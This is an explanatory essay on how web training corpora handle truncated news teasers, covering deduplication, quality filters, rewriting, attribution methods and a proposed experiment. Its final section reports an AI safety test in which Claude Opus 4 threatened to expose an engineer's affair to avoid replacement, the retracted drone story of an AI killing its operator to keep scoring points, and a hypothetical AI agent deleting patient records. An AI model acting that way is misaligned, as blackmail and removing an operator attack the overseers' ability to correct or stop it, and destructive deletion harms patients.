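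Deduplicating crawls from newest to oldest should favour corrections, because it removes old pages that match newer ones. *RedPajama* (2024) used this order for the second version of its corpus, and Hugging Face tried it with MinHash on more than 90 crawls. This removed over 90% of the text that earlier filtering had left in the oldest crawls and reduced the corpus to 4 trillion tokens. But a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on a sample of this corpus scored hardly any better on benchmarks than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated. When Hugging Face deduplicated each crawl separately, it kept 20 trillion tokens and got a better model.

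To find out why, Hugging Face researchers trained models on text from a single 2013 crawl. Models trained on the 10% that survived deduplication across all crawls did worse than models trained on the 90% that it removed. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge groups of copies, some with hundreds of thousands of pages. Removing smaller groups too could lower the quality of the data, because pages with no copy in any other crawl may be worse and would make up more of what remains.

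The benchmarks measured general ability, so they can't show whether removing old versions gave the model more accurate beliefs about the news. But the result influenced later corpora. Essential-Web removes exact copies across crawls, but near-duplicates only within each crawl. The first-day hospital article from one crawl and the corrected article from the next would both remain in the corpus. An aggregator that never made the correction could add another copy of the old figure in every crawl, as long as something else on its page had changed.

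FineWeb2, which covers many languages, deduplicates across all crawls, then repeats some of the remaining documents according to how many duplicates they had. This step, called rehydration, improved performance even in languages where deduplication alone had not helped. It could also restore some of the weight that a widely copied article lost in deduplication.

*Dated Data* shows that old versions of a page left in a corpus can affect which version a model predicts best. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well different models predicted each one. They called the month whose versions a model predicted best its effective cutoff. Pythia, a family of open models, had an effective cutoff of March 2020 because the builders of its corpus had deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from that month.

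The researchers then tested versions of Pythia trained on a deduplicated corpus. Deduplication removed the extra copies of the March 2020 text but left many older versions from Common Crawl, which differed too much to count as duplicates, so the models' effective cutoff moved to an earlier date.

Deduplication missed some almost identical copies in other corpora. C4 was supposed to keep only one copy of any repeated run of three sentences, but the researchers found two pages with the same run that differed only in their spacing. Another corpus excluded Wikipedia's own site, yet models trained on that corpus still predicted Wikipedia pages from around January 2020 best, because other sites had copied them.

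Developers could use repetition in the same way for news, by including extra copies of corrected articles. How well this would work is unknown. *Dated Data* also tested models on New York Times articles, but it used different articles for each month rather than successive versions of the same articles. It therefore could not show whether a model had learned an original figure or its correction.

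## Do quality filters remove teasers, and what else do they remove?

Quality filters remove some teasers but keep others, and they also discard many full news articles. Simple length and punctuation rules keep the hospital teaser as long as its subscription notice is still on the page. One widely used classifier barely changes the ratio of truncated pages to news articles, while another roughly halves it.

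### Rules about length and punctuation

Many corpora still use some of the rules Google researchers wrote for C4. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. They also discarded any page with fewer than five sentences.

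In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested these rules one by one. The punctuation rule improved scores on one benchmark more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. They dropped it, kept the others and added three rules of their own. FineWeb removes a whole page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines. *Essential-Web v1.0* also has a minimum length of 50 words.

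The table below applies these rules to the hospital teaser, with and without its notice, and to a front page of ten headlines as long as the hospital one. The headline, the opening paragraph and the notice each count as one line.

| Rule | Teaser with notice | Teaser without notice | Ten bare headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4: lines must end in punctuation | Loses its headline | Loses its headline | Loses every line |
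| C4: at least five sentences | Passes with seven | Fails with three | Fails |
| FineWeb: over 12% of lines end in punctuation | Passes with 67% | Passes with 50% | Fails with 0% |
| FineWeb: under 67% of lines are short | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| FineWeb: under 10% of characters in repeated lines | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Essential-Web: at least 50 words | Passes with 80 | Passes with 60 | Passes with 70 |

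C4 removes pages with fewer than five sentences. The teaser's opening has only three, but the page stays in because the subscription notice adds four more. If text extraction removes the notice, C4 removes the page. C4 also removes the page if the notice asks readers to turn on JavaScript, because it deletes any line containing that word. A teaser with five sentences of news would pass with or without the notice.

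C4's punctuation rule deletes the hospital headline but keeps the lead, so the model still trains on the claim that an AI agent deleted 40,000 patient records and on the hedge about an internal memo. The rule would help more with articles whose headlines overstate the text, like some of the medical reports that Buhse and colleagues rated. It would also delete the headlines in "related stories" boxes, which FineWeb's rules mostly leave in place because they apply to whole pages.

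If a page breaks off in the middle of a sentence, its last line has no final punctuation, so C4's rule deletes that line. If the line is the whole opening paragraph, none of the story remains. C4 therefore removes the most obviously truncated text and keeps teasers that end with a complete sentence.

FineWeb's rule on repeated lines could remove some teasers by accident. Text extraction sometimes outputs a headline twice, once from the page's title and once from the article. On the hospital page, the second copy would make up 9% of the characters and both copies together 18%, so whether the rule removes the page would depend on whether the software counts one copy or both. In the full article, both copies together would make up under 3%.

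The 50-word minimum is the low end of what Google described as a usual free sample, 50 to 100 words. It would remove a page with only the hospital headline and the first sentence, but not the longer teaser. None of the rules would remove a front page with enough headlines and a full sentence under each.

Rules like these also remove text that developers want. Idahl and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that standard rules removed 18% of high-quality tokens, and that turning the rules off for high-quality documents made models more accurate. If developers do this, whether a teaser stays in the corpus will depend more on its classifier score.

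### How two classifiers score a page

The FineWeb-Edu classifier estimates how useful a page would be for teaching children. To build it, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. A page earned its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, and its third for introducing key concepts from a school curriculum, even if it wasn't comprehensive. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these scores and kept the FineWeb pages it scored at least 3. Hugging Face reports that this removed 92% of FineWeb.

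The hospital teaser would probably score 0 or 1. The full article would not score much higher, because a test database is not part of a school curriculum. The highest scores require detailed reasoning and thorough explanation, which a teaser has no room for and most news reports would also lack.

The DCLM classifier, named after a project for comparing training datasets, gives high scores to text that resembles good answers to questions. Its developers trained it on examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It scores a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, the project's corpus contains the top-scoring 10% of pages.

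The classifier may give a teaser a low score if it includes a notice such as "subscribe to continue", because such phrases are probably rare in GPT-4's answers. But it has no direct way to recognise that a story is incomplete, and it may also give complete news stories low scores, because phrases such as "police said on Tuesday" don't sound much like an answer to a question.

### What the classifiers keep

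Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to their corpus of 200 billion tokens. For each classifier, they kept the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the text. The table below shows how the shares of several page formats changed. Its last two rows, calculated from these shares, compare the amount of possible teaser text with the amount of news article text.

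| | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated pages | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Content listings | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Long reads, editorials and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Truncated text per unit of news | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Truncated text and listings per unit of news | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

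FineWeb-Edu reduces truncated pages, listings and news articles by similar proportions, so it hardly changes the balance between them. DCLM roughly halves the amount of truncated text relative to news, but it also cuts the news share by more than half. The truncated share after DCLM is so small that, with rounding, its ratio to news could be 0.06 rather than 0.05.

Many listings have nothing to do with news, so the two ratios that include them may make DCLM look more effective than it is. The filter cut product pages from 11.5% to 2.8% of the text and cut listings by a similar proportion, so many of the listings it removed may have been product catalogues. If it kept most of the news listings, the balance between headlines and full articles could have improved less than it appears to have, or even worsened.

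The table also can't show which pages the filters kept within each format. Wettig and colleagues trained one model on randomly chosen pages with the same mix of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's selection. It achieved 84% of the filter's average improvement on their tests, so most of the benefit came from the kinds of page the filter kept. For DCLM, the figure was only 35%, so its choice of individual pages within each kind must matter more. DCLM might prefer thorough news articles to short ones, which would remove some of the teasers that WebOrganizer mistook for complete articles, but nobody has reported whether it does.

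Both filters increased the share of long reads and editorials, which often explain an event better than the first day's reports. DCLM also increased the share of comment sections. The corpus had about 0.9 tokens of comments for every token of news before filtering, 3.2 after DCLM, and 0.7 after FineWeb-Edu. Most comments are not about news, but some come from people who have read only a headline. A filter could remove the hospital teaser but keep a long discussion of the patients who supposedly lost their records.

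The filters also remove most of the news. The original corpus had 18 billion tokens of news articles, and the filtered ones have about 2 billion for FineWeb-Edu and 1.2 billion for DCLM, so a news article has roughly a one in nine chance of passing the FineWeb-Edu filter and a one in 15 chance of passing the DCLM filter. Copies of the same teaser would have similar scores, so a filter would tend to keep or remove them together.

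For a minor incident like the one at the hospital, probably neither the teaser nor the full article survives filtering. A model trained only on the filtered text would know nothing about the incident. It might still guess wrongly when asked, but it would not have learned a false version from a teaser. If thousands of pages covered a major incident, some would almost certainly remain, and the balance between teasers and articles would matter more.

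Stricter selection can still let incomplete pages through. Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers to sort its pages into five quality levels. Idahl and colleagues checked 10,000 documents from each level and found incomplete ones even in the level labelled "high". They argue that a single score can't represent every property that matters, because a page can score well overall and still have a serious fault.

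### Why test scores would not reveal the problem

Developers usually choose a filter by training small models on filtered and unfiltered text, then comparing their test scores. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, a model trained on unfiltered text scored 30.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the score to 34.3%, and the DCLM filter raised it to 33.4%. On HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, FineWeb-Edu lowered the score from 57.5% to 56.0% and DCLM raised it to 59.0%.

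Neither test includes questions about what happened at a hospital last year, so a filter could remove every article that mentioned the test database without affecting either score. Penedo and colleagues also used six other tests, all about science or common sense.

Their method for choosing tests also excludes questions about individual events. They wanted tests whose scores varied little between models trained on different random samples of the same corpus. Each model they used to compare filters was trained on about 28 billion tokens from one crawl, while an average crawl had about 208 billion after deduplication. A sample of that size would lack a single report about the hospital about six times out of seven, so a question about the hospital would give different results from one sample to the next. This is a sensible reason to reject the question as a test of general ability, but it leaves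 only tests that are insensitive to rare facts.

Another experiment by Wettig and colleagues suggests that choosing data by test scores can increase the weight of truncated pages relative to news. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of page formats, then used the results to predict which mixture would score best on each test.

| Mixture | Truncated pages | News articles | Truncated text per unit of news |
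|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 0.9% | 9.0% | 0.10 |
| Best for MMLU | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.20 |
| Best for HellaSwag | 0.2% | 7.0% | 0.03 |
| Best for both | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.03 |

The mixture for MMLU contains half as much news as the original corpus but just as much truncated text, so the ratio of truncated text to news doubles. A larger model trained on this mixture scored 32.0% on MMLU, up from 30.3%, so a developer who looked only at that score would consider the mixture an improvement.

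The result shows that a mixture can improve a common test score while doubling the weight of truncated pages relative to news, but not that truncated pages help with exams. The method penalised mixtures that differed greatly from the original corpus, and such a small category may have had too little effect on the scores for the method to change its weight. The researchers also warn that their predictions are sensitive to noise.

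Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated FineWeb only on academic benchmarks, and suggest that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable. Many people ask models about the news, so such tests might include questions about events. Those questions would detect the effect of teasers only if they covered facts that usually appear late in an article.

### What training on short, popular posts does

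One experiment has tested whether short, attention-seeking text harms a model, although it used social media posts instead of teasers. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four small models on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined "junk" in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies in total, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, reposts or replies. Under the second, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked out posts with superficial topics or sensational wording.

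Each training set had about 1.2 million tokens. After this training, the models were briefly fine-tuned to follow instructions and then tested on reasoning and other abilities. The results below are for Llama 3 8B trained on data with different shares of short, popular posts.

| Share of junk posts | Science questions, with written reasoning | Finding and using information in long texts |
|---|---|---|
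| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

When the model got a science question wrong, it had usually skipped the reasoning. Further training on 50,000 examples of following instructions repaired only part of the damage and left the model 17.3 points below its baseline on these questions.

Shortness alone caused some of this harm. When Xing and colleagues selected posts only by length, the model trained on short posts scored 10 points lower on the science questions than the one trained on long posts. When they selected only by popularity, the gap was 16.6 points. On the long-text tests, length mattered slightly more than popularity. Sensational posts did less damage than short, popular ones, and in most tests of reasoning and long texts the effect disappeared once at least a fifth of the posts were higher quality.

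Teasers are also short, and publishers write them to attract attention. But truncated pages make up only 0.9% of the text, and in this experiment even a 20% share of posts had almost no effect on the two scores in the table. If teasers harm reasoning in the same way, the effect is probably too small to notice.

The experiment measured reasoning, the use of long texts, safety and personality, but not beliefs about events. A model could do well on all of these tests and still believe that patients lost their records. There may be an indirect connection, since a model that has learned to skip written reasoning might lose a chance to recall the test database, but Xing and colleagues did not test this.

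### Rewriting pages instead of removing them

Developers increasingly have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting can turn a messy page into clean prose or produce several new versions of a good page when high-quality text is scarce. Idahl and colleagues cite BeyondWeb, a 2025 project that reported 7.7 times faster training with systematically rephrased documents.

Models have difficulty recalling facts from late in a document. Filtering does not fix this, but rewriting full articles could. A rewriter could turn the hospital article into questions and answers, including one about whether any patient lost medical information. The answer would mention both the hospital and the test database in one sentence. Lee, Huang and colleagues' results with different kinds of document are a reason to expect this to work.

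The same instructions would be risky with a teaser. A rewriter producing questions and answers about the hospital might well include a question about what happened to the patients, although the teaser doesn't contain the answer. A careful model would leave the question out or write that the report did not say, but a less careful one would answer that the patients lost their records, much as Matsumaru and colleagues' headline-writing models filled in plausible details. Current models are much better at keeping to a source, but it is not known how often they add false details when rewriting truncated news pages.

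An invented detail could do more damage than the original omission, because the rewritten page would state that patients lost data, while the teaser only leaves the reader to infer it. If a developer made ten versions of each teaser, the claim would also appear in several kinds of document, the sort of variety that led to deeper beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Errors that differed between versions might partly cancel out, but rewrites of the same teaser would tend to contain the same error.

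Rewriting could also remove the signs that a page is incomplete. A model asked to clean up the hospital page would delete the subscription notice as clutter, and might cut "according to an internal memo". A classifier that scored the original page low could score the rewritten one higher, so a teaser that a filter would have removed could return to the corpus as a polished article.

Rewriting can also turn a complete article into a teaser. If the instructions ask for a short summary, the rewriter may mention the deletion but omit that the database was a test one.

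Developers could reduce these risks by rewriting only complete pages. Essential-Web's labels for missing content and propella-1's labels for fragments would make this fairly easy, though they would miss some teasers. For truncated pages, developers could instruct the rewriter to state only what the text supports and to mention that the rest of the article is missing. The safest option would be to find the full article elsewhere in the corpus and rewrite both pages together, so that the claim and its qualification end up in the same document.

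## How can a belief be traced to the pages that taught it?

The surest way to trace a belief to particular pages is to retrain the model without them and see whether the belief disappears. Retraining is expensive, so researchers often search the training data instead. A search can show that the data contained a claim, but not that the model learned it from any particular page. Both approaches require access to the training data, which many developers keep private.

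### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a search tool for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool finds runs of words in a model's answer that also appear in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds, using the same kind of suffix array as deduplication software. To avoid trivial matches, it keeps the runs whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The tool also works with the newer Olmo 3, according to an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

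If an OLMo model repeated the opening of the hospital story, OLMoTrace could find pages with the same wording. The tool first shows only 80 tokens around each match, so a researcher would have to open the pages to see which end at a subscription notice.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The model may have learned the claim from a page with different wording, which the tool would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

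Researchers can also search for corrections that are missing from a corpus. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 2,082 passages of European Union law that officials had corrected after publication. A legal training dataset still had the wrong version of 95.5% of them. Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages, without showing them the text. When a model gave one of the two versions, it was the wrong one 45% of the time.

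The search found these errors in the dataset, but Gracia found no sign that training on them had made a difference. A legal model trained on a collection that included the dataset preferred the wrong version in 53.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the general model it was built from. An AI model made nearly all of the study's judgements about the texts, with little human checking.

### Finding passages that do not repeat the name

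The most important sentence in the hospital article might be "The records were copies in a test database." A search for the hospital's name would miss that sentence if the name appeared only in a different passage. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by labelling mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia.

Gottesman and colleagues labelled mentions of entities in the text using hyperlinks and two kinds of software. Hyperlinks identify an entity reliably but usually mark only its first mention. Entity linking uses context to tell whether "Buffalo" means the city or the football team, and coreference resolution connects a phrase such as "the team" to a name elsewhere in the document. The researchers then trained 12 models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on the labelled text and recorded the passages used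 at each step of each model's training.

This method was tested on 1,000 entities. For 66% to 80% of them, depending on the type of search, it found more relevant passages than searching for names did. At least 97% of the passages it retrieved were relevant, compared with 27% for a search that included nicknames and ignored capitalization. Removing coreference resolution made little difference, but the AI model used to rate relevance was given each passage alone and often failed to identify whom a word like "his" referred to. The test is therefore weak evidence about sentences like the one about the test database.

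The labels also helped explain which factual questions the models answered correctly. Accuracy correlated more closely with the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer than with the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. The largest model learned frequent facts faster but also forgot them faster, and the researchers could not explain why.

Researchers could use this method on news to count how many passages mention the deletion and how many mention the test database. News pages lack Wikipedia's links, but entity linking worked reasonably well without them. A minor incident would probably have no entry in the database of entities, so researchers would need to add one.

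### Comparing models with and without a page

Counterfactual memorization measures how much better models predict a document if they have trained on it:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x.

Accuracy here is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. If models trained on the hospital article predicted 60% of its tokens correctly, and models not trained on it predicted 35%, the article's score would be 0.25.

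Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, calculated this score for news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each corpus, they trained 400 small models, each on a different random quarter of about 2 million documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document and 300 were not, so the researchers could score every document with the same 400 models.

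Unusual text, such as tables and passages in capital letters, scored highest. The next highest scores were mostly for news reports of specific events, including one about a Texas student's suspension that scored 0.28. Two nearly identical pages about stock options scored only 0.04. Among news articles with near-duplicates, scores fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. A model that had not been trained on one copy had often been trained on another, so removing a single copy changed little.

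A widely copied headline could therefore score close to zero even if the model knew it well. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, using 1,000 models trained on questions and answers. Adding four near-duplicates of a text cut its measured effect on its own prediction to about a third, yet the models' answers then overlapped about five times as much with the original answer. To measure the hospital teaser's effect, researchers would need to remove all its copies together.

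The same subtraction can measure how one document affects the prediction of another. Training on a news agency story about Pope Benedict XVI raised the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' models on another site's copy by 0.12. The effect was 0.07 for two differently worded reports of a hockey game. Shared wording could usually explain such effects, though the researchers expected more capable models to show them between texts that shared only meaning. To study belief, one could replace the second document with the statement "No patient lost medical information" and compare the probabilities that models trained with and without the teaser assign to it.

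Other methods estimate a document's effect with less computation. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models trained on opposite halves of a dataset give an unbiased but noisy estimate. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers using them to study where a model's social reasoning comes from. However, *Rewriting History* cites evidence that such estimates can give high scores to documents that don't state the fact in question.

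### Editing the data and retraining

*Rewriting History* describes a way to test a group of documents by repeating only part of a model's training. The researchers used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies of them, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training.

The researchers first chose facts that a model began to get right at one checkpoint and kept getting right at later ones. One might be that Paris is the capital of France. They then searched the text the model had trained on just before that checkpoint for documents containing both "Paris" and "France", and replaced them with unrelated documents. Finally, they repeated the training from an earlier checkpoint, keeping the other documents in their original order. Even exact repeats of the training gave slightly different models, so they ran each version five times.

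Removing the documents that contained both names made the models less accurate on the chosen facts and barely affected other facts. But accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers removed every document that contained either name, the models did not learn the facts, but this meant removing 17% to 44% of the documents instead of 0.5% to 4.7%. Moving documents with both names earlier in training helped the models learn the facts sooner.

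The models may have learned the remaining facts from earlier text or by connecting several documents. Similarly, a belief about the hospital could remain after recent teasers were removed, even if teasers had taught it. If the belief weakened, that would be good evidence that the removed pages contributed to it. The experiment covered only the beginning of pretraining and mostly well-documented facts, so the results could differ for a rare incident.

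For teasers, restoring the missing body of each article would be a more informative edit. Few researchers could do this for real news, because they would need the full text of every paywalled article. Invented news avoids this problem because the researchers would already have the full text.

### A proposed experiment on teasers

A proposed experiment would train otherwise identical models on different versions of the news about 800 invented events. The material could be written using the method from *FictionalQA*, which had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write news articles, blog posts and other pages about fictional events, along with questions about them. *FictionalQA* then marked the questions that GPT-4o could answer only when given the relevant document.

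Each event would have 16 differently worded articles of 800 tokens, and the first 80 tokens of each would serve as a teaser. For half the events, the body would qualify the headline, for example with the detail that the deleted records were copies. For the other half, it would confirm what the headline suggests, so that models could not learn to distrust every headline. Every first report would also include a wrong number, corrected only on separate 80-token pages.

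| Model | Pages per event, equal documents | Pages per event, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 16 articles | 16 articles |
| Teasers only | 16 teasers | 160 teasers |
| Mixture | 8 articles, 8 teasers | 8 articles, 80 teasers |
| Teasers and corrections | 12 teasers, 4 corrections | 120 teasers, 40 corrections |
| No news of the events | None | None |

Ordinary web pages would fill the rest of each corpus, so that all the models trained on the same total amount of text.

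If the models are trained on equal numbers of documents, the experiment measures the effect of paywalls cutting short a given set of pages. Each model trained only on first reports sees the headline claim on 16 pages, but the teaser model gets a tenth as much text about each event as the full-article model. Training on equal numbers of tokens instead measures the effect of a developer replacing articles with the same amount of teaser text. The teaser model then sees the claim on 160 pages, so it might believe the claim more strongly because of repetition rather than because the body is missing.

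The full articles would come to about 10 million tokens, or 0.01% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Hubble*, training pairs of models that differed only in whether the corpus included certain extra passages. These passages made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and each was inserted between 0 and 256 times, at random. A passage had less effect in a larger corpus, so the teaser experiment should also vary the number of copies.

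Sharing training runs with other studies would reduce the cost. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments while training a single 1.5-billion-parameter model and found little interference between them. The teaser experiment could also use a single model, with each event assigned to a different row of the table. But full articles about some events might then teach the model to doubt headlines about others.

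Models gradually forget text they stop seeing, so corrections placed at the end of training would have an unfair advantage over earlier teasers. Researchers should compare this order with a shuffled one, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. They could also test whether dates help models favor the correction. Gracia showed models the original and corrected versions of a legal passage side by side, and they chose the corrected one only 53% of the time. With a date and the word "corrigendum" on the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. Those labels were in the prompt, and their effect in training data is unknown.

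After training, the researchers would measure four things separately.

| Measure | Example question | Sign of distortion | Sign of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | Has an AI agent deleted anything at this hospital? | Yes | Yes |
| Qualification | Has any patient there lost medical information? | Says yes more often than a model with no news | Says it doesn't know, or guesses like a model with no news |
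| Correction | How many records did the agent delete? Was it more than 10,000? | Keeps the old number after reading the correction | Gives no number, or says it is unsure |
| Stated confidence | How likely is your answer to be right? | Much more confident than accurate | No more confident than accurate |

If a teaser model can't state the headline claim, it has learned too little for its other answers to be useful. The question about patients shouldn't mention the deletion, because otherwise a model trained without news of the event could infer the harm from the question.

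The correction needs two questions because a model can stop repeating a false number and still overestimate the true one. As training continued, Tian and Rizoiu's models gave the false figure of 183 arson cases less often, dropping from 22 of 48 answers to 3. The true figure was 24, but when the researchers checked whether each answer was above 50 or 100, errors rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text made 68 of these errors, so the false posts explain only part of them. This is another reason to include a model with no news of the events.

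To separate distortion from ignorance, consider only the events with a qualification. Let P be the average probability that a model gives to the false conclusion that patients lost information. Then

P(teasers) − P(full articles) = [P(teasers) − P(no news)] + [P(no news) − P(full articles)].

The first bracket measures distortion, which is how far reading teasers moved the model towards the false conclusion. The second measures ignorance, which is what a model fails to learn without the full articles. If P were 70% after teasers, 30% with no news and 10% after full articles, distortion would account for 40 points of the 60-point gap between teasers and full articles, and ignorance for the other 20. If P were only 30% after teasers, there would be no distortion, and the whole 20-point gap would be ignorance.

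Researchers could also check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The teasers would not show which events have a qualification, so a model trained only on them should be right about the harm roughly half the time. If its average reported confidence were 90%, it would be overconfident. Small models may be unable to report their confidence sensibly, so researchers could also continue pretraining a larger open model on the invented news. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for doing this with OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

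With 400 qualified events, the difference between two models' shares of false answers would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. A 10-point difference would therefore be fairly easy to detect, but the researchers should repeat each training run to account for random variation between models.

If the teaser and full-article models gave equally wrong answers, that alone would not show that teasers are harmless, because the full-article model might have failed to recall the qualification, as the older models trained on film articles often did. The researchers would need to find a model that could recall it before concluding anything about what the teasers left out.

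## Do models hold distorted beliefs about AI incidents?

No one appears to have published a test of what current models believe about particular AI incidents, so the answer is unknown. The coverage of three real incidents shows what a teaser could leave out, but not what any model learned from it. The closest experiments show that training a model on writing about AI can change how it behaves, and that later training undoes part of the change. These experiments varied what the documents said but did not test the effect of cutting them short.

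### A drone simulation that never took place

At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it to hold fire. He said the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After further training not to do that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary of the talk, and the story spread.

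A personal blog's repost of the opening of Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue* is a real counterpart to the hospital teaser. The post contains Vice's headline, a quotation from Hamilton and the article's first sentence, about 80 words in all, followed by a link to the rest. Nothing on the page indicates that the story was wrong. The blog's owner has posted a notice refusing consent for AI training, and it is unknown whether any developer has used the page.

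On 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reported that he now called the simulation a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, though he still thought the outcome plausible. The same day, an Air Force spokesperson told Air Force Times (2023) that no such simulation had taken place.

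A model that learned only the teaser would mistake a thought experiment for a test, because the teaser is an early report that was never updated. To conclude that someone died, the model would also have to miss the word "simulated", which appears in both Vice's headline and its lead. The blog's title makes that error easier because it keeps only the first four words of the headline, "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue".

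Truncation explains only some of this. The first day's full articles had no correction either, so a crawler that stored a full article would still have collected the false claim. Truncation matters for pages that editors updated later, because it can cut off the correction. Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* (2023) kept Vice's headline and lead and added the Air Force's denial as the last line of the post. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* has the denial in its second paragraph, just after the point where many teasers would stop.

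Short pages can also spread the correction. Tuquero's (2023) fact-check for PolitiFact put the denial in its headline, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*. Willison (2023) quoted two sentences from the Society's summary on his blog and later added a one-sentence update calling the simulation a thought experiment. A model trained on either page's opening lines would probably learn more accurate information than one trained on Vice's full article from the first day.

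### Claude and the engineer's affair

The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page report on its safety tests. In one group of tests, Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could infer from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair.

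Headlines about Claude's blackmail attempt omitted that it happened in a test. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* uses the present tense, as if describing a habit. The Decoder's headline went further and described Claude blackmailing an engineer, who existed only in the test scenario.

The summary above Fortune's article *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) mentions "a fictional test". The article's first sentence states that the model often resorts to blackmail, and the test appears only in the next paragraph (Fortune, 2025). If text extraction dropped the summary and a paywall cut the article after one sentence, the teaser would not mention that the blackmail happened in a test.

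The researchers had told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, an instruction that Willison quoted from Anthropic's report. Anthropic also explained that the blackmail occurred when Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The BBC included both qualifications, but well below the headline.

The teaser would therefore wrongly suggest a real workplace instead of a constructed test, and it would also go out of date. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs of a later version of the test, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so. Models from other developers had blackmailed too, so a reader of the early headlines could also wrongly conclude that only Claude had the problem.

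### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) covered them for the Associated Press. The headline mentions AI alongside the outages but does not claim that AI caused them. In the third paragraph, the Trump administration reports "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals caused them. The companies make similar statements in the thirteenth paragraph, and Microsoft says in the fourteenth that its outage did not come from "AI / agents".

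Many outlets republished the story, and several made teasers from it for the page description, a short text that search engines and social networks can display under the headline. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette used the first paragraph of Grantham-Philips and colleagues' story, which lists the outages. I-100, a radio station, used the first two. CP24, a Canadian news channel, ran the Associated Press story with a one-sentence description about fears that disruptions could be the new normal. All three descriptions end before the story reaches the word "zero".

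A reader of these teasers could easily conclude that AI had caused the outages. Another outlet's headline, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), presupposes that it did.

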